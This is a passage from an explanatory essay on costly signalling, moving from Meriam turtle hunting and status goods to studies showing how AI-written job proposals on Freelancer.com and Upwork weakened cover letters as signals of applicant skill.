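Hunters also have more children. Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird (2003), in *The benefits of costly signaling*, counted an average of 2.3 living children for hunters and 1.3 for other men, although the two groups were about the same age. At the rates they observed in each age group, a hunter would have 4.0 children by age 50 and another man 1.7. These projections depend on a small number of older men, and the clearest differences were among men in their twenties. But hunters still had more children in an analysis that included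 all the men and allowed for age.

Turtle hunters don't have more children simply because their families eat better. Among the 13 men whom islanders named as the best fishermen, the seven who also hunted turtles averaged 4.3 living children, while the six who only fished averaged 0.7. Gratitude for the meat doesn't explain the difference either, because collecting turtles supplies more meat to more people, and collectors had no more children than other men once the analysis took hunting into account. Family background also doesn't explain it, since 17 hunters averaged 3.1 children and their non-hunting brothers averaged 1.2.

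The comparison between brothers is the best evidence here, but the stronger and healthier brother may be more likely both to hunt and to find a wife, and she might notice his health without knowing that he hunts turtles. Smith and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out without an experiment, which would be unethical. The benefit to the audience is also uncertain. Smith and Bliege Bird (2000), in *Turtle hunting and tombstone opening*, suggested that observers gain as well as hunters, but the later study found no practical way to test whether allies or rivals made better decisions because of what they learned.

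The evidence for an equilibrium also has a gap. If hunting separates able men from others, a less able man must do worse by trying to lead a hunt than by staying at home. The finding that hunters have many children doesn't show this, because it leaves out men who tried to become hunters and failed. Returning with nothing does harm a leader, because every guest can see that there is no turtle at the feast, but nobody has measured whether this affects his chances of marriage.

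### When hunting gets easier

The seasons provide a natural test of what happens when a signal becomes easier to send. From May to September, the turtles are 16 to 20 kilometres away in rough, murky water. In the nesting season, the turtles are near the island in clear, calm water. A turtle is also less impressive then, because guests can't be sure whether the hunters caught it at sea or picked it up on a beach.

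Bliege Bird and colleagues predicted that less skilled men would lead hunts mainly in the easy nesting season. They found that hard-season leaders were on average 7.9 years older than nesting-season leaders, and age is a good guide to skill among hunters. The four youngest leaders, aged 18 to 22, led only in the nesting season and worked as jumpers for the rest of the year.

This fits the models, which predict that when a signal becomes easier to send but still takes some effort, the equilibrium shifts so that a wider range of people send it, and shifts back when the signal becomes harder again. However, the comparison covers only 30 hunts, and a crew that lets beginners practise in calm water would produce the same pattern even if nobody cared about signals. It would help to know whether guests give less credit for a turtle caught in the easy season.

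The Meriam lived almost entirely by gardening, fishing and hunting until the Australian government extended welfare payments to them around 1975. By the 1990s they bought much of their food from the shop and had nearly given up gardening, but they still hunted turtles for feasts. The custom survived a large change in how people fed themselves, but without similar records from before 1975, we can't tell whether hunting has become more or less useful for gaining standing.

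### How much a catch reveals

In 2018, the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and his colleagues examined how well the reputations of Hadza hunters in Tanzania predicted their skills, and called reputation "a noisy signal". The next year, he published a critical review of how researchers had applied costly signalling and the handicap principle to hunter-gatherers.

Among the Meriam too, luck makes hunting a noisy signal of skill. At low tide, men spend 63% of their time on the reef trying to spear fish, although gathering shellfish yields about five times as much energy. The most active spearfisher in the study by Bliege Bird and colleagues failed on two of nine outings, while the others failed on ten of 15. If one man in ten is as good as he is, a neighbour who sees a man bring home fish once can infer only a 21% chance that he is one of the best. After four successful outings in a row,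 the chance would be 77%. Neighbours can learn that much about a man who fishes every week. They learn much less from turtle hunts, because the average hunter took part in only about two of the 37 that the researchers recorded.

The evidence that spearfishing brings recognition also comes largely from that one man. He received 23 of the 61 nominations for best spearfisher, and the less active men in the sample received none. Bliege Bird and colleagues point out that knowing who was skilled with a spear would have been more useful when men ambushed each other with spears, so the signal may have continued after losing one of its uses.

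Catching a turtle is a sign of skill because unskilled men can't easily do it. The fuel wasted on hunting adds little to the signal, since a clumsy crew can burn as much as a skilled one and still come home without a turtle. This agrees with Penn and Számadó's argument that honest signals don't have to be wasteful. Cheaper fuel would therefore barely change what a turtle shows about a hunter's skill, but a device that let anybody find and catch one would make it worthless as a signal, even if the device were expensive.

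### Platinum cards and full diaries

People in modern cities can buy signs of status instead of hunting for them. *Status Goods* (2018), by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues, describes a field experiment with an Indonesian bank that marketed platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others a plain product with the same benefits. Demand for the platinum card was higher, so some customers must have wanted the label itself. People were also more likely to use platinum cards in social settings, where others could see them.

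Someone who buys an expensive watch may admire the workmanship, so most evidence on luxuries can't isolate the demand for a signal. This design avoids that problem because the two bank products differed only in what they conveyed about their owner. The experiment doesn't show how much observers learned from the card, or whether they treated its owner any better.

In another experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence that other people's status cards reduce the value of one's own. A card signals less wealth when more people qualify for it. If a bank gives platinum cards to the richest 10% of its customers, for example, the average holder is richer than 95% of customers. If the bank extends the offer to the richest 20%, that figure falls to 90%, even though the card costs its holders the same as before. If the bank then issued a more exclusive card to the top 10%, the equilibrium would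 move to that card, and observers would learn from it what they used to learn from platinum.

Veblen described leisure as a signal of high rank, since only the rich could afford not to work. In *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017), Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan argue that a busy, overworked life now signals status instead. In their experiments, American participants attributed higher status to people who seemed busy, because they saw them as competent, ambitious and in demand.

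A change in the cost of leisure could explain this. A landowner in Veblen's day lost no wages by spending a day at the races, while a labourer lost a day's pay. Suppose the people at the top are now surgeons and executives who earn 1,000 a day, and a clerk earns 100. A day off then costs them more than it costs the clerk, so it no longer sets them apart, and it may even suggest that nobody needs them. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell imagines a similar reversal for college. If the most able people began to skip it and start companies, a degree could become a bad sign.

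In this case, busyness has replaced leisure as a signal of status, but people still compete for rank and observers still try to work out who has it. The experiments show only how people judge busyness today, so the historical part of the argument relies on Veblen's account of his own time. The change also isn't universal, since Italian participants still associated leisure with higher status. Italy has much the same technology as the United States, so differences in wages are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bellezza and colleagues attribute part of the difference to beliefs about social mobility, because hard work is a better sign of future rank where people think it improves their social position.

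### A minute and a half of writing

On Freelancer.com, a global marketplace for small digital jobs, applicants sent employers a price and a short written proposal. They spent an average of about a minute and a half reading and writing to produce this signal, whereas Spence's applicants spent years studying. Freelancer applicants who took more time usually wrote proposals better suited to the job.

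Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined what happened to these proposals once language models could write them. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform gave many paying members a tool that wrote a proposal with one click. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the particular job. They also used records of workers' clicks to estimate how long each proposal took.

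The "after" column below covers jobs posted from late March 2024. The first two rows give the price cut that would have raised a worker's chances of getting the job as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement.

| | Before language models | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of a better-tailored proposal** | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| **Value of a better reputation score** | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| **Average tailoring score** | 5.2 | 7.5 |
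| **Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring** | +1.7 percentage points | None detected |

Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, higher than almost any that workers used to write themselves. Employers could still see differences between proposals, since the scores were more spread out than before. They put less weight on those differences because better-tailored proposals no longer came from workers who did better work (last row).

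The evidence suggests that proposals had largely stopped working as a signal. If the equilibrium had only moved, as when Spence's employers respond to cheaper education by requiring more of it, the best proposals would still have come from the best workers. Galdin and Silbert know the results only for workers who got the job. An employer who hired someone despite a poor proposal may have had another good reason, which would hide some of the proposal's value. But the same problem existed before language models, when the relationship between proposals and results was still clear.

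It is harder to interpret why employers were still willing to pay $14.85. They may have been slow to adjust, or have liked dealing with someone who seemed to understand the job, even if it made no difference to the result.

The time workers spent on an application was still a good sign of how well they would do the job. By Galdin and Silbert's estimates, doubling that time was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in the chance of a five-star job before language models and about 3.2 points afterwards. But employers can't see the time, and they could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. The platform could show employers how long each applicant had spent, but that would probably work only until workers learned to leave the page open without working on it.

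### What the simulation adds

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability get 19% fewer jobs and workers in the bottom fifth get 14% more. These are their most widely quoted figures, but nobody has observed such a change in actual hiring. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market as it was before language models and then removed written proposals completely, so the simulated employers choose by price, reputation and the few other things they can see about a worker.

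Able workers lose out partly because they tend to ask for higher wages, so when they can't show they are worth it, cheaper workers get the job. The total effects are small, with 1.5% fewer jobs filled and wages 5% lower. Employers as a group do slightly better because lower wages more than make up for weaker workers. The simulation leaves out other possible effects of language models, such as helping weak programmers write good code. It also estimates ability from effort, by working out how able a worker must have been to find that much effort worthwhile.

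The simulation therefore estimates what would happen if proposals became useless and employers found no new source of information. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, and they could look for other information about applicants.

### How quickly employers noticed

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform's writing tool from January to September 2023. Their data include 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by the overlap between the important words in the cover letter and those in the job description. They compared workers whose membership gave them the tool with workers who didn't have it, and found that using the tool increased tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations.

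The association between tailoring and callbacks, meaning contact from the employer, fell by 52%, with the decline beginning in the first month. The association with job offers disappeared. Tailoring counted for 70% less than before in letters written with the tool and 36% less in letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but the result suggests that people who still wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit of tailoring because others had stopped writing theirs.

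Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the change gave tailoring 51% less weight afterward, and those who hadn't gave it 28% less. This adjustment was much faster than most of the changes in custom described in earlier sections. An employer can ignore cover letters whether or not other employers do, whereas a family that gives up a marriage custom needs other families to give it up too.

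Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed. This is compatible with the simulation, since a 1.5% fall in the number of jobs filled would be hard to detect over a few months. The simulation's main prediction concerns which workers get the jobs, and market-wide figures can't show that.

### When cheap writing reveals skill

In Benzell and Fradkin's interview, Cowgill explains that AI can make ability easier or harder to judge from application letters, depending on who gains most from using it. Suppose that able applicants write letters worth 7 points, others write letters worth 4, and employers notice differences of more than 2 points. If AI adds 1 point to the able applicants' letters and 4 to the others', both end up with 8 and employers can't tell them apart. If it adds 4 points to the able applicants' letters and 1 to the others', the difference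 grows from 3 points to 6, and employers should encourage everyone to use AI.

Cowgill's example of the second case is art. A trained artist who knows how to describe a picture may get much better results from an image generator than a beginner. The task must also leave room for excellent work to stand out. In the example with letters, if no letter could be worth more than 8 points, able applicants would gain only 1 point from AI, and the difference would stay at 3 points instead of growing to 6.

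Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright tested this in an experiment with job applicants and entrepreneurs. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), AI made the letters of experts and non-experts more alike, which reduced the accuracy of screening. Evidence from Freelancer.com fits this pattern. Workers who had written better-tailored letters before the tool was introduced gained less from it, and each standard deviation of earlier skill cut the average gain by about half.

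Workers can still add something of their own to the letter the tool writes, but most sent it unchanged, and more than three-quarters of the letters went out within a minute. The better writers spent longer on changes. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer, when the average chance was 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the editing may not have caused this increase, because workers may take more trouble over jobs that suit them, which they would have had a better chance of getting anyway.

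*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on how recruiters respond to cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants. This didn't lead to more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that applicants had written themselves.

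That could create a new signal, since a good letter written without AI would show skill that a generated one doesn't. But it works only if recruiters can tell the two apart. On Freelancer.com, employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and letters written without it lost value too. If writing "no AI was used" on an application brought a reward, anyone could write it. Recruiters would need a way to check the claim, such as asking applicants to write the letter in front of them.

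### What employers looked at instead

Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com gave reputation 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact, but no more when making final offers. Galdin and Silbert's figures, from a later period, show a larger rise in the value of reputation, from $28 to $46.

This was a reasonable choice. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation one standard deviation better was associated with a chance of a five-star job about 8 percentage points higher before language models and about 7 points higher afterwards. For a better-tailored proposal, the difference had been between 4 and 5 points at best. Reputation also comes from finished jobs, which applicants can't invent with a writing tool.

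Established workers still competed for jobs and could still show that they were good, because their records on the platform replaced written proposals as a signal once proposals stopped working. Newcomers, who had never had a job on the platform, had no record to use instead. Their share of applications rose from 13% before language models to 21% afterwards, just as a record became more important.

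Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. In their model, an employer sees each applicant's qualifications and work history but has to rely on the applicant's own account for everything else. Some applicants are better than others at improving that account, for reasons the employer can't observe. As these differences grow, a good account increasingly reflects skill at writing accounts. Once the differences are large enough, the best rule for society is to ignore the accounts and choose by qualifications and work history alone.

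Before that point, Qian and Yu recommend that the employer accept applicants with strong records directly and let some of the others compete on what they write about themselves. This would at least keep a way in for newcomers. It would also spare people with good records the trouble of polishing an application that the employer doesn't need.

A different change may be under way on Upwork, another large marketplace for freelance work. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork workers from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, workers' profiles as a whole, including education, experience and ratings, became about 7.8% less important for demand in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, compared with unexposed work. Price became about 1.1% more important. Siddiq and Zhang think AI is making the work itself more uniform, so clients have less reason to pay for a better worker.

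This could be consistent with the growing value of reputation on Freelancer.com, because the studies measure different things. Siddiq and Zhang combine reputation with other parts of the profile and compare types of work, whereas the Freelancer.com studies compare signals within programming and marketing. Clients could be relying more on reputation than on letters while caring less about quality in general. Siddiq and Zhang also saw most of each profile only as it stood in March 2026, and their data exclude people who had closed their accounts.

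If they are right about the cause, the consequences go beyond making a signal easier to send. In Spence's model, employers want to identify able applicants because able workers produce more. If a tool made everyone equally productive, employers would not pay more for ability, and applicants would have no reason to signal it. Employers wouldn't look for a replacement for the cover letter, because they would no longer need the information. The 7.8% decline on Upwork is far from that outcome, although the effect was still growing when the study ended.

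Where quality does matter, employers can ask for something harder to fake. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which recruiters chose candidates for final interviews using either résumés or information from AI-led interviews. Candidates chosen using the AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. The method may be most useful for early-career technical jobs, when résumés contain little information, and could help some of the people who lose most when employers rely on work history. But it depends on candidates answering for themselves. Applicants who secretly get help could weaken this signal, just as the writing tool weakened proposals.

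In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Neither study of Freelancer.com measured how many employers have started to do this, and a trial takes more of the employer's time and money than reading a letter. But unlike a written application, a trial lets the employer see the kind of work they would be paying for, even if the worker uses AI.
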